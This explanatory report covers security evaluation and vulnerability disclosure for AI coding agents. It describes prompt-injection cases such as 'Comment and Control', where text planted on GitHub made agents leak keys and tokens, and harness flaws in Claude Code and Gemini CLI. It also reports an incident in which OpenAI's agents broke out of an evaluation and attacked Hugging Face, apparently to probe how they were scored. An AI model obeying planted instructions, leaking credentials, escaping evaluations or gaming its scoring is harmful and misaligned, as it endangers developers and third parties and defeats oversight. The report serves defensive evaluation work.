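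A fair test would give developers the same requests and projects as agents, with the same reminder about security and no access to the original fix. It should also include a group of developers working with agents, because many companies would use agents that way. The developers should be unfamiliar with the projects, or they might remember the fix, which some models have memorized.

Such a test would be affordable on a small scale. If an engineer spent a day on each of 40 tasks, at the $100 an hour that Haynes assumes, one group would cost about $32,000. The margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, which is too wide to detect small differences but narrow enough to distinguish a 20% failure rate from a 60% one.

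## Vulnerability reports and incidents from deployed agents

Tests and benchmarks examine an agent under prearranged conditions. Security researchers also look for flaws in agents that customers already use. They usually publish what they find through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately and withholding the details until the vendor has had time to fix each flaw. Buyers can use the resulting records, which are free and dated, to learn how a product failed and how its vendor responded.

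### From a private report to an updated machine

One flaw in Claude Code, which the security company Novee reported in 2026, went through every step of the process. The flaw let a hijacked agent send data out through a website that Claude Code could contact without asking the developer.

The researcher starts with a private report. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks for the type and severity of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and any plans to publish. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. Its staff then triage the report by checking that the flaw is real, new and within the program's scope. If it is, the vendor writes a fix. Anthropic closed this route in version 2.1.163.

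The flaw also needs an identifier, which only a CVE Numbering Authority can assign. There were 502 of these organisations at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. GitHub assigned CVE-2026-54316 to the Claude Code flaw. The official record, the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), appeared on June 23 and lists every version from 0.2.54 up to the fix as affected.

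Finally, the vendor publishes an advisory and customers update. In an advisory that GitLab reproduces, Anthropic tells customers with automatic updates that they already have the fix and advises everyone else to install it. Updating can take a long time. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists Red Hat's own OpenShift Dev Spaces as shipping with version 2.1.138 of Claude Code, which is affected, and gives the status as "Fix deferred". A company using that product may not have known that it contained Claude Code, but its security software can use the identifier to detect it.

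Reports can also arrive faster than people can fix the flaws. Anthropic uses Claude to look for flaws in other people's open-source software, and by November 2 it had disclosed 5,087 of them to 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026). It knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports may be recent, so the final share could be much higher.

### Model, harness or settings

Vulnerability disclosure works best when the problem is a single fault in a product with one owner. A successful attack on a coding agent usually needs a model that follows planted instructions, a harness that allows the resulting action, and a customer who has given the agent access to something worth stealing. The model developer, the harness developer and the customer can each reasonably say that another could have prevented the damage.

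The CVE record for Claude Code attributes the vulnerability to the harness. It treats hijacking the model as a precondition, since a reliable attack required some way to put untrusted content in front of the model. The fix closed one route for data to leave, but Claude may well follow planted instructions as often in version 2.1.163 as it did before. A buyer can take "fixed" to mean that this route is closed, but not that Claude is any more resistant to prompt injection.

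This choice also affects the severity score. The CVE record lists a score of 6.0 ("medium") under CVSS 4.0, partly because the attack depends on particular conditions and on the user taking some action. Intruder, a security company, also lists a score of 9.1 ("critical") under CVSS 3.1. That score is for an attack that requires no user action and lets the attacker alter data, whereas the 6.0 score is for one that only lets the attacker read it.

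Customers' settings mattered more in the case of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. *Gemini CLI* (2026), Google's April 24 advisory in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes two problems. When Gemini CLI ran in an automated pipeline, it trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it, so files in an outsider's pull request could cause malicious code to run on the machine. In a mode that approves actions automatically, it also ignored the customer's list of permitted commands.

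Google changed both behaviours in version 0.39.1 and told customers to review every affected workflow as well as install the update, because some workflows would stop loading their settings and others might fail without an error. A maintainer could get a broken workflow running again by declaring the folder trusted, but this would bring back much of the old exposure if the folder contained a stranger's files. Google therefore asked customers whose workflows handle untrusted input to harden them first.

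A flaw in the model itself fits this system badly because a CVE record divides versions into affected and unaffected, with no obvious place for an attack that only works less often after a change. A vendor can avoid the problem by classifying the behaviour as something other than a vulnerability, as Anthropic did when Rehberger reported his attack on auto mode.

### Comment and Control

On April 15, 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack he had developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. It worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. All three read text that outsiders can write on GitHub, and instructions planted in that text made them reveal keys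 and access tokens.

All three vendors had received private reports and paid for them. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* lists the bounties as $100 from Anthropic, $500 from GitHub and an undisclosed amount from Google. Guan's post, which ThreatCluster republished, puts Google's at $1,337. Anthropic also raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and updated its documentation, according to a Register article posted on ThreatCluster.

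Anthropic's bounty terms of May 7 set a payment of $100 for reports that lead it to describe a risk in its documentation. If the same rule applied in April, the $100 paid for a flaw rated 9.4 reflected how Anthropic responded to the flaw more than how severe it was.

None of the three vendors assigned a CVE or published an advisory at the time. Guan told The Register that he knew some users were "pinned to a vulnerable version" (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). Pinning means setting a workflow to keep using one version so that an update can't break it. These users would not have received a new version automatically, and their security software had no CVE to check for.

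The vendors had some reason not to treat Comment and Control as an ordinary vulnerability. Prompt injection affects every agent, and a separate CVE for each successful wording would produce thousands of records that nobody could act on. But customers could have responded to an advisory about this attack by updating the tool or keeping valuable keys away from any agent that reads strangers' text.

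VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reported that one vendor's system card had predicted the problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly included a warning that the feature was not hardened against prompt injection. That warning would help an evaluator decide what to attack. It would do very little for a maintainer who added the security reviewer to a repository by following the installation instructions, since few people read the system card of the model behind a tool before installing it. The same warning in the installation instructions would have reached far more of the people at risk.

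### What changed afterwards

Google published its Gemini CLI advisory nine days after Guan's post. The advisory covers the GitHub tool that Guan had attacked, but credits Elad Meged of Novee and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security.

Meged presented his full findings at the Black Hat security conference in August. He had found the same kind of flaw in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex (Witts, 2026, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*). One part of the product marks something as safe, and a later part relies on that mark for more than it was meant to cover. All three vendors released mitigations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, and the Claude Code and Gemini CLI flaws had received CVEs in June. Customers of those two products could therefore learn of the flaws and update weeks before Meged's talk.

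The entry point and the damage were similar to those in Comment and Control, but the public records were far better. The vendors may have learned from the criticism in April, but the faults also differed. Meged's were mistakes in the harness, which a vendor can correct in a particular version, while Guan's attack depended much more on the model following a stranger's instructions. CVEs are better suited to harness mistakes, so the improved records are only weak evidence that the vendors' attitudes changed.

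Even the better records had gaps. Google's CVE record for the Gemini CLI flaw, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (CVE Program, 2026), appeared on June 24, two months after the advisory. Security software that looks only for CVEs would have missed the flaw during those two months. The record also covers the malicious settings file but not the ignored list of permitted commands, so a customer who read only the CVE would have learned about one of the two problems. It gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, while *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, also lists a score of 7.8 under an older version of CVSS.

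Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority on July 28, according to Callahan, and can now assign identifiers for its own products. This removes a practical obstacle, but it also gives Anthropic more say over which reports count as vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's pilot rules, a researcher that uses frontier AI to find flaws can assign an identifier after 72 hours if nobody else has. This applies only when the product's supplier is not a numbering authority, so it wouldn't cover Anthropic's products.

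Vendors also fix some flaws without telling customers. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* describes a sandbox flaw that Anthropic fixed in March 2026 without a CVE or a mention in the release notes. Anthropic replied that it had found the flaw before the researchers reported it and had recorded the change in a public repository. That reasonably answers the charge that it ignored a report, but most customers don't read a vendor's code changes.

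### Bounty terms and legal protection

A vendor's bounty terms show which failures it accepts as its own. Anthropic's are unusually informative about coding agents:

| Type of report | Treatment in Anthropic's terms of May 2026 |
|---|---|
| A way around Claude Code's permission prompt for commands | Welcome, but likely to count as a duplicate while Anthropic works on a broader fix |
| Other software runs a file that Claude Code changed in auto-accept mode | The user's responsibility |
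| A flaw in a GitHub Action | Non-core, unless the researcher shows that it affects a core asset |
| A flaw in a beta or research preview | Non-core for the first month |
| A risk that Anthropic decides to document | $100, at Anthropic's discretion |
| Jailbreaks and other problems with the model's responses | Outside the program, with a separate email address |

Most of these rules are defensible. A developer who lets an agent edit every file in a folder has accepted some risk, and a company already replacing its permission checks doesn't want to pay for repeated reports of the same weakness. But the rules give researchers less reason to study new features, which few people have examined, and GitHub Actions, where Google's flaw and Comment and Control did damage. A low number of bounty reports about those areas is therefore poor evidence that they are safe.

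Bounty amounts can't be used to rank vendors either. Google paid over 13 times as much as Anthropic for its part of Comment and Control, but each vendor judged a different product under different rules. Bounty programs are also changing quickly because AI makes bugs easier to find. According to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year. Within a week of that news, Apple capped how many bugs a researcher can file and Google repriced its rewards.

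Researchers also need legal protection, because breaking into a computer system can be a crime even when the intention is to help. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules, but reserves the "sole determination" of what good faith means. The promise can't bind anyone else. An attack such as Comment and Control involves both the agent's maker and GitHub, so a researcher may need permission from both companies, and from the customer if the test uses a customer's repository.

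The protection is less certain when a vulnerability involves both the model and the software. Anthropic's 2025 policy excluded adversarial testing of its models, and the 2026 terms exclude problems with the model's responses. A prompt injection starts with the model's response but can lead to a stolen key. Anthropic's payment to Guan suggests that it accepts at least some of these reports, but a cautious researcher might want written confirmation before starting.

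Anthropic also asks researchers not to publish anything until it gives written permission. It says it fully supports their right to disclose and only wants to coordinate the timing. Its terms refer to the guidelines of HackerOne, the company that hosts the program, but set no deadline of their own for granting permission. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that when the company finds flaws in other people's software, it gives the maintainers a limited time before it publishes the details. A similar time limit for reports about Claude Code would make researchers more independent, because Anthropic could no longer delay publication indefinitely.

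### What a count of vulnerabilities can show

The security company Mindgard has reported 37 findings in more than 15 AI coding tools. This is good evidence that a class of fault exists across the industry, so buyers should ask any vendor about it. But the findings don't show which tool is safest. The average is fewer than 2.5 per tool, and a tool with one finding may have fewer flaws than a tool with five, or Mindgard may have spent less time on it.

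Official counts have the same weakness, and sometimes even the total is unclear. Radical Notion, a website that collects CVE records, has two pages for Claude Code because the records use two versions of the vendor's name. *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* lists 34 records, and *Anthropic claude code Vulnerabilities* lists 26. Some flaws may appear on both pages, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

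Vulnerability counts also rise when people search harder. According to Epoch AI, the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs published across all software in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The increase probably came about because Anthropic, OpenAI and others had begun using AI models to find existing flaws, since ordinary software can't have become that much worse in two months.

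A vendor that assigns a CVE to every flaw, pays researchers and publishes its harness tends to have a longer record of vulnerabilities than one that does none of these. Buyers who penalise vendors for a longer record give them a reason to fix flaws without disclosing them. The dates in the record are more useful than the number of entries, because they show how long customers waited for a fix and whether the vendor warned them.

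Neither of Radical Notion's pages includes a flaw from the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. This is mildly reassuring, but a hijacked agent acts with the developer's credentials, so a theft could easily look like normal work. The absence of known attacks is therefore weaker evidence that no attacks have happened for agents than for a web server that crashes when attacked.

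### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation on products with digital elements, has required manufacturers to report some vulnerabilities and security incidents. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also report severe security incidents that affect the product. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

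A coding agent that customers in the EU install on their own machines very probably counts as such a product. An agent that runs entirely on the vendor's servers is a harder case, because the regulation covers remote processing mainly where a product can't work without it. Many vendors sell both versions under the same name, so a buyer should ask which versions the vendor thinks the duty covers.

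The duty to report applies only when a flaw has been used in an attack, so it would probably not have applied to any of the flaws above. Guan and Meged demonstrated theirs in their research. The CVE record for the Claude Code flaw listed no exploitation when the record was published, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) listed the Gemini CLI flaw as not known to be exploited as of November 15.

According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 6 August 2026, ENISA Announced Its CVE Root Now Covers 20* (2026), people often misunderstand how a CVE record relates to a notification under the Cyber Resilience Act. A CVE record is public and can describe a flaw that nobody has exploited, while a notification goes to the authorities because somebody has exploited one. A vendor can therefore comply with the reporting rules and still leave buyers without a public record of most of the flaws in its products.

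The rules also depend on what the vendor knows. If an agent on a customer's laptop follows a stranger's instruction and leaks a key, the vendor may never hear about it. The rules will work better for agents if customers keep logs and tell the vendor when something goes wrong.

### Two accounts of one incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. On August 26, OpenAI and METR each published a report on the incident. The two reports are a useful model for reporting incidents with deployed products, although these agents were being tested rather than working for a customer.

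OpenAI could explain how it set up the evaluation and what it did after discovering the attack. METR examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. It concluded that their actions seemed mainly aimed at working out how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. This conclusion is an interpretation, and it is more believable from METR than it would be from the company whose agents did the damage.

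METR's investigation was still limited, because METR itself described it as brief and OpenAI controlled the systems the agents ran on. An outside investigator in that position should list the records it requested but did not receive. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack, which neither OpenAI nor METR controlled, and a customer whose coding agent is hijacked may also have such evidence. After Comment and Control, however, customers had Guan's detailed account but no public advisory from Anthropic, Google or GitHub to compare it with.

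## What a checkable report should contain

After the attack on Hugging Face, outsiders could compare OpenAI's account with METR's. Most coding agent releases have at most one report, so buyers need to be able to check that report without a second one to compare it with.

Few reports on AI systems make this possible. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 of them from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly they described different aspects of an evaluation. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators got the job and who paid them. Developers wrote most of the 20, and might see no need to mention payment when testing their own models. But the seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government AI institutes also scored 0 on that point, though a sentence or two would probably have earned them a 1.

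### The claim, the product and the attacker

A good report starts with the exact claim being tested, worded so that a result could contradict it. "Our agent is secure" is too vague, because the vendor can respond to any successful attack by saying the claim didn't cover it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to specify why they developed a test and which contexts its results apply to.

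The evaluators should identify the product they tested: the harness version, the model's dated name, the permission mode, the sandbox and network rules, the installed MCP servers, and the credentials the agent can access. They should also give the dates of the first and last runs, since a vendor can change the part of the product that runs on its servers without changing any version number.

Evaluators often leave out details needed to repeat their tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published AI benchmark results and found that at least one basic setting needed for repetition was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these settings and developers 0.0%. The benchmarks covered AI in general, so the figures for agent security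 may differ, but a security test has more settings to record than a question-and-answer benchmark.

The report should next describe the threat model, listing what it excludes and the reason for each exclusion. Brundage and colleagues give lack of resources, irrelevance and denial of access as possible reasons. A buyer should react very differently to "we ran out of time to test MCP servers" and "the vendor would not let us test them".

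### The evaluator and the test

The report should name the evaluator and whoever paid for the evaluation, and describe what the evaluator could see. It should also quote the contract's terms on publication, because an evaluation described as "independent" may still be subject to a veto. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations that Brundage and colleagues cite, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It would also be useful to state the share of the evaluator's income that comes from the vendor. In other fields, 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees from one client is a common warning level, though the AI market may be too small to apply that threshold.

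The vendor should get a chance to correct factual errors before publication. Brundage and colleagues want the record to include the vendor's objections, so that readers can see what was disputed and how the evaluator responded.

Before the first run, the evaluators should register the number of scenarios, the definition of success and the rule for stopping. Otherwise they could stop when the results look good, or decide afterwards not to count a success they don't like.

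A report should define success by what the agent did rather than by signs that it might have done so. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hacking benchmark that counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a database log, even if the database had never run it. This overstated the agents' performance by 32.5%.

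If a language model does the grading, people should check a sample of its decisions. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which several governments ran, two models judged whether agents had behaved safely. The models disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient than the annotators in most languages.

Evaluators also need to check for bugs in the test environment. In the same exercise, two agents ran into bugs in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Such bugs make an agent look worse in a test of ability, but they can make it look safer in a hijacking test, because an agent that crashes before sending the stolen file seems to have resisted the attack. Zhu and colleagues recommend using an automatic solver to show that each task is possible. The equivalent for a hijacking test would be a scripted agent that obeys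 every planted instruction. If the grader doesn't record a successful attack in every scenario, something in the test is broken.

### Results, failures and fixes

The results should include the number of attack attempts, the number that succeeded, an uncertainty interval for the success rate, and the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed during the attacks. The share of completed tasks matters because an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score in a hijacking test. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark, because those tasks were impossible and the right response was to change nothing.

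A report should also give the results for each scenario. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) distinguishes an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails on different tasks each time. Suppose attacks on two agents both succeed 2% of the time. Attacks on the first always succeed in two of 100 scenarios and never in the other 98, so the vendor may be able to find out what the two have in common. Attacks on the second succeed 2% of the time in every scenario, so an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts at any one of them has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

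For each failure, the report should give the entry point, the effect, the credentials involved and how many times the attack worked when the testers repeated it. It should also state the assumptions behind any severity score, because CVSS scores for the same flaw can vary a lot. Another evaluator should be able to obtain the logs and the attack itself, though they don't have to be published online.

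The section on fixes should treat the harness and the model separately, because repeating the exact attack is enough to check a fix only in the harness. For a change to the model or a classifier, the section should report how often new attacks succeed and what share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, both before and after the change.

The last two items are what the evaluators withheld and why, and which events end the report's validity. Staufer and colleagues call these events "obsolescence criteria" and give substantial fine-tuning, changed components and a new context of use as examples. For a coding agent, the list should include any change that would suspend a good certificate, such as a new default model, and any change to the network rules. The report also needs a fixed expiry date, because customers may never hear about a change on the vendor's servers.

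| Item | Counterpart in a traditional audit | Status | Difference for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Objective of the review | Changed | The claim may concern a rate instead of the presence of a flaw |
| Harness version and settings | Commit hash and configuration | Same | None |
| Model and test dates | Usually none | New | Outsiders may be unable to confirm which model answered |
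| Threat model and exclusions | Scope and rules of engagement | Same | Text that the agent reads is an additional entry point |
| Evaluator, payer, access and veto | Names of the firm and client | Changed | Access to the vendor's servers matters more |
| Test design, attempts and success criteria | Method and person-weeks | Changed | The number of different scenarios matters more than hours |
| Success rate with an interval | List of confirmed flaws | New | "Not reproduced" becomes an upper limit |
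| Useful work retained | None | New | An agent can avoid attacks by doing less |
| Failures | Findings with steps to reproduce | Changed | A model failure also needs a count of repeated attempts |
| Fixes and retests | Exact repeat of the original test | Changed | An exact repeat is enough only for the harness |
| Withheld material | Redactions | Changed | Vendors can train on attacks that evaluators publish |
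| Events that end validity | Version and date of the review | Changed | The product can change without a new version number |

Traditional audit methods apply unchanged to everything outside the model. Evaluators can keep the version constant, agree on the scope, show the faulty lines of code, and repeat the same steps after a patch. When the model is involved, three of the usual audit conclusions need statistical replacements. The report should give an upper limit on the attack success rate instead of "no findings", a count of successful attacks instead of "reproduced", and success rates on new attacks before and after the patch instead of "fixed".

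### An invented example

Suppose that a coding agent called Larkspur, which does not exist, comes with a whitepaper that claims "our agent resists prompt injection". After an evaluation, the vendor might be able to claim this instead:

> The attacker is a stranger who can write only in a public issue and has one attempt. Against Larkspur 4.2.1 with default settings and the model dated October 20, 2026, this attacker gets the agent to send a secret outside the sandbox in fewer than 1% of bug-fixing tasks like those in the test (95% confidence).

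The invented report adds that the vendor paid for the evaluation and could comment on the draft but not block it. The testers ran 299 scenarios between November 2 and 13, each with a different project, bug and planted text, and no secret left the sandbox. Larkspur completed 224 of the 299 tasks (75%, with an interval of 70% to 79%), compared with 242 (81%) when the issues contained no attack. The evaluation did not cover rule files, MCP servers, attackers who try repeatedly, or the security of the code that Larkspur writes. The result expires in three months, or sooner if the vendor changes the model, the default permissions or the sandbox.

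Another team can now prove the vendor wrong. If the team built 300 new scenarios by the same method and saw ten leaks, the revised claim would be very hard to defend, whereas even 300 leaks would not have contradicted the original claim.

The number 299 comes from the formula for tests with no successes. To support "below 0.1%" in the same way, the testers would need 2,995 scenarios, about ten times as many.

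The scenarios have to be independent, so Larkspur's testers could not have written 30 and run each one ten times. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *r* is 0.5, 300 runs count as only about 55 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5%. When some attacks succeed, evaluators can estimate *r* from the results. CAISI tested a type of statistical model suited to this kind of estimate on results from 22 language models and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. When no attack succeeds, evaluators cannot estimate *r* from the results, so writing more scenarios is safer than repeating a few.

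A lenient grader also raises the number of scenarios needed. If the grader misses a quarter of successful attacks, the testers need 398 scenarios with no recorded success to support a claim of an attack success rate below 1%.

If one attack had worked, the testers could still have supported the claim with 473 scenarios, but only if they had chosen that number in advance. Suppose they planned to stop at 299 scenarios if no attack worked and to continue to 473 if one did. An agent with a true attack success rate of 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. This is a practical reason to register the stopping rule.

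Such a test can be harsh on vendors. An agent with a true leak rate of 0.5%, which satisfies the claim, would get through 299 scenarios without a leak only about 22% of the time, so a failed test doesn't show that the claim is false. A vendor that expects a rate close to the limit should pay for a larger test that allows for a few leaks.

None of this arithmetic covers an adaptive attacker, so the report on an adaptive test has to supply other information:

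- the attackers' experience, the hours they spent and what they knew about the defence
- every attempt, including the failures, and whether the attackers could see how the agent responded
- the share of scenarios they had broken after 1, 10 and 100 attempts
- how often their best attack worked when somebody else tried it on new tasks

The attackers should also have to show that they are skilled enough to test the agent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that the results of adversarial testing depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity. Larkspur's vendor could let the same team attack a copy of the agent with one of its defences switched off. If the team breaks that copy in an afternoon but can't break the real product in two weeks, that is some evidence that the defence works. If it breaks neither, the buyer can't tell whether the agent is secure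 or the team lacks the skill to break it.

### Who should get the attacks

To repeat a hijacking test, another evaluator needs the attacks it used, and publishing them is the simplest way to share them. But criminals can use published attacks immediately, and the vendor can train on them, so that the next test with the same attacks overstates the agent's security. UK AISI says it is an open question what evaluators should share.

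Delaying the release of test details works well for flaws in the harness, because the vendor can patch them and the evaluator can publish once customers have updated. It works less well for attacks on the model, since no patch fully prevents them. If the evaluator waits a year, the report will probably describe a product nobody uses any more. A late release is still useful because outsiders can check for a faulty grader or scenarios that could never have worked, and judge how far to trust the evaluator next time.

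A third party can also keep a test set private and run it on every product. NIST is trying this on other kinds of AI, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Its programme tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text. For coding agents, this approach would make products easier to compare and keep the attacks from criminals. However, as with private benchmark tasks, outsiders could not check the scenarios for mistakes.

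The test set may also be less private than it sounds. Most coding agents send their prompts to a model on the vendor's servers, so the vendor receives each attack the first time the third party uses it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the evaluator's consent. They also suggest adding canary data to the set. Canary data here means recognisable text that lets evaluators check later whether a model has trained on the set, not the fake secrets in a hijacking test.

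Evaluators can share the full report under a confidentiality agreement, so customers with a security team can examine the attacks before they buy. Smaller customers get only the summary, which the vendor has an incentive to make flattering. Brundage and colleagues propose having the auditor attest that the summary is fair. That helps, but the agreement may still prevent a researcher who finds a mistake in the full report from telling anyone.

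The three methods work better together, because some parts of a test are riskier to publish than others. The evaluator can immediately publish the legitimate tasks, the grader, the classes of attack and the result for each scenario, since these help an attacker very little. The evaluator gives the working attacks to a third party, which reruns them on new versions of the agent. Before the report is published, a second evaluator repeats a random sample of the tests under a confidentiality agreement. After a fixed period, perhaps a year, the third party publishes the old attacks and replaces them with new ones.

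The evaluator should also publish a hash of the withheld attacks on the first day. Any change to the files would change the hash, so outsiders could later confirm that the attacks released were the ones used in the test. Publishing a hash costs almost nothing. The second evaluator costs more, but without one, nobody outside the original test could check the attacks while the product is still on sale.

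### Where existing guidance disagrees

Official guidance only partly covers this kind of report. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, excludes red-team tests, agent evaluations and the interpretation of results. The draft guidance that NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 includes agents but covers only automated benchmarks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard that helps outsiders judge whether a developer has reported a test in enough detail, but it initially covers chemical and biological tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a more general draft that is meant to be extended, so evaluators could adapt it to coding agents.

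The largest disagreement is about how much access assessors should have. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues want deep access to non-public information, including internal records and staff. Each additional person with access to a model's internals adds a security risk, but a developer that decides what is necessary can withhold information the assessor needs to find problems.

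The access an evaluator needs to test a coding agent depends on the claim. An evaluator can check whether the sandbox blocks a network address using only the product, but needs records from the vendor's servers to confirm that customers receive the model in the report. If the report lists which of the evaluator's requests the vendor refused, buyers can at least see which claims went unchecked.

Zhu and colleagues encourage benchmark makers to publish both the data and the software that runs the test, and to take measures to stop models from training on them. The International Network suggests that evaluators can reduce the risk of such training by keeping questions or answers private. The recommendations differ partly because researchers who share a benchmark need to find each other's mistakes, while an evaluator who tests products for buyers needs attacks that the vendors haven't prepared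 for.

In their comment on the NIST draft, Princeton's researchers say it presents the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas they consider repeated runs essential. They used five per task in their own study of 14 models. For a claim about an average rate, such as Larkspur's, a limited budget is better spent on new scenarios than on repeated runs. Once an attack has worked, however, evaluators should repeat it, because the vendor needs to know whether it works every time or one time in fifty.

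There is also no agreement on how strict a template should be. Reuel and colleagues designed their format so that a partly completed card is still useful, because evaluators have tended not to adopt long forms. Brundage and colleagues prefer a standard structure that leaves auditors free to choose their methods. For security reports, fixed headings seem better, as long as "not tested" is an acceptable entry. A required entry under "MCP servers", for example, prevents both accidental omission by the evaluator and deliberate omission by the vendor. But a strict template won't produce complete reports by itself. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks, none met every reporting criterion.

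### Questions for a buyer with only a whitepaper

Many buyers will have no report of this kind, only a whitepaper that describes the agent's safeguards. They can send the vendor these questions:

1. Which harness version, model and settings did you test, on what dates, and do new customers get the same settings?
2. What could the attacker write, and what did the agent have to do for an attack to count as successful?
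3. How many different scenarios did the testers use, how often did they run each one, and how many attacks succeeded?
4. What share of its legitimate tasks did the agent complete during the attacks?
5. Who wrote the attacks, who paid for the test, and could you have stopped the testers from publishing?
6. Which failures did the testers find, and did they check your fixes with new attacks?
7. What change to the product would make you withdraw the result?

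A vendor may have good reasons to answer some of these questions only under a confidentiality agreement. A buyer with time for only one should ask the third, because it is the hardest to answer without having run a test.
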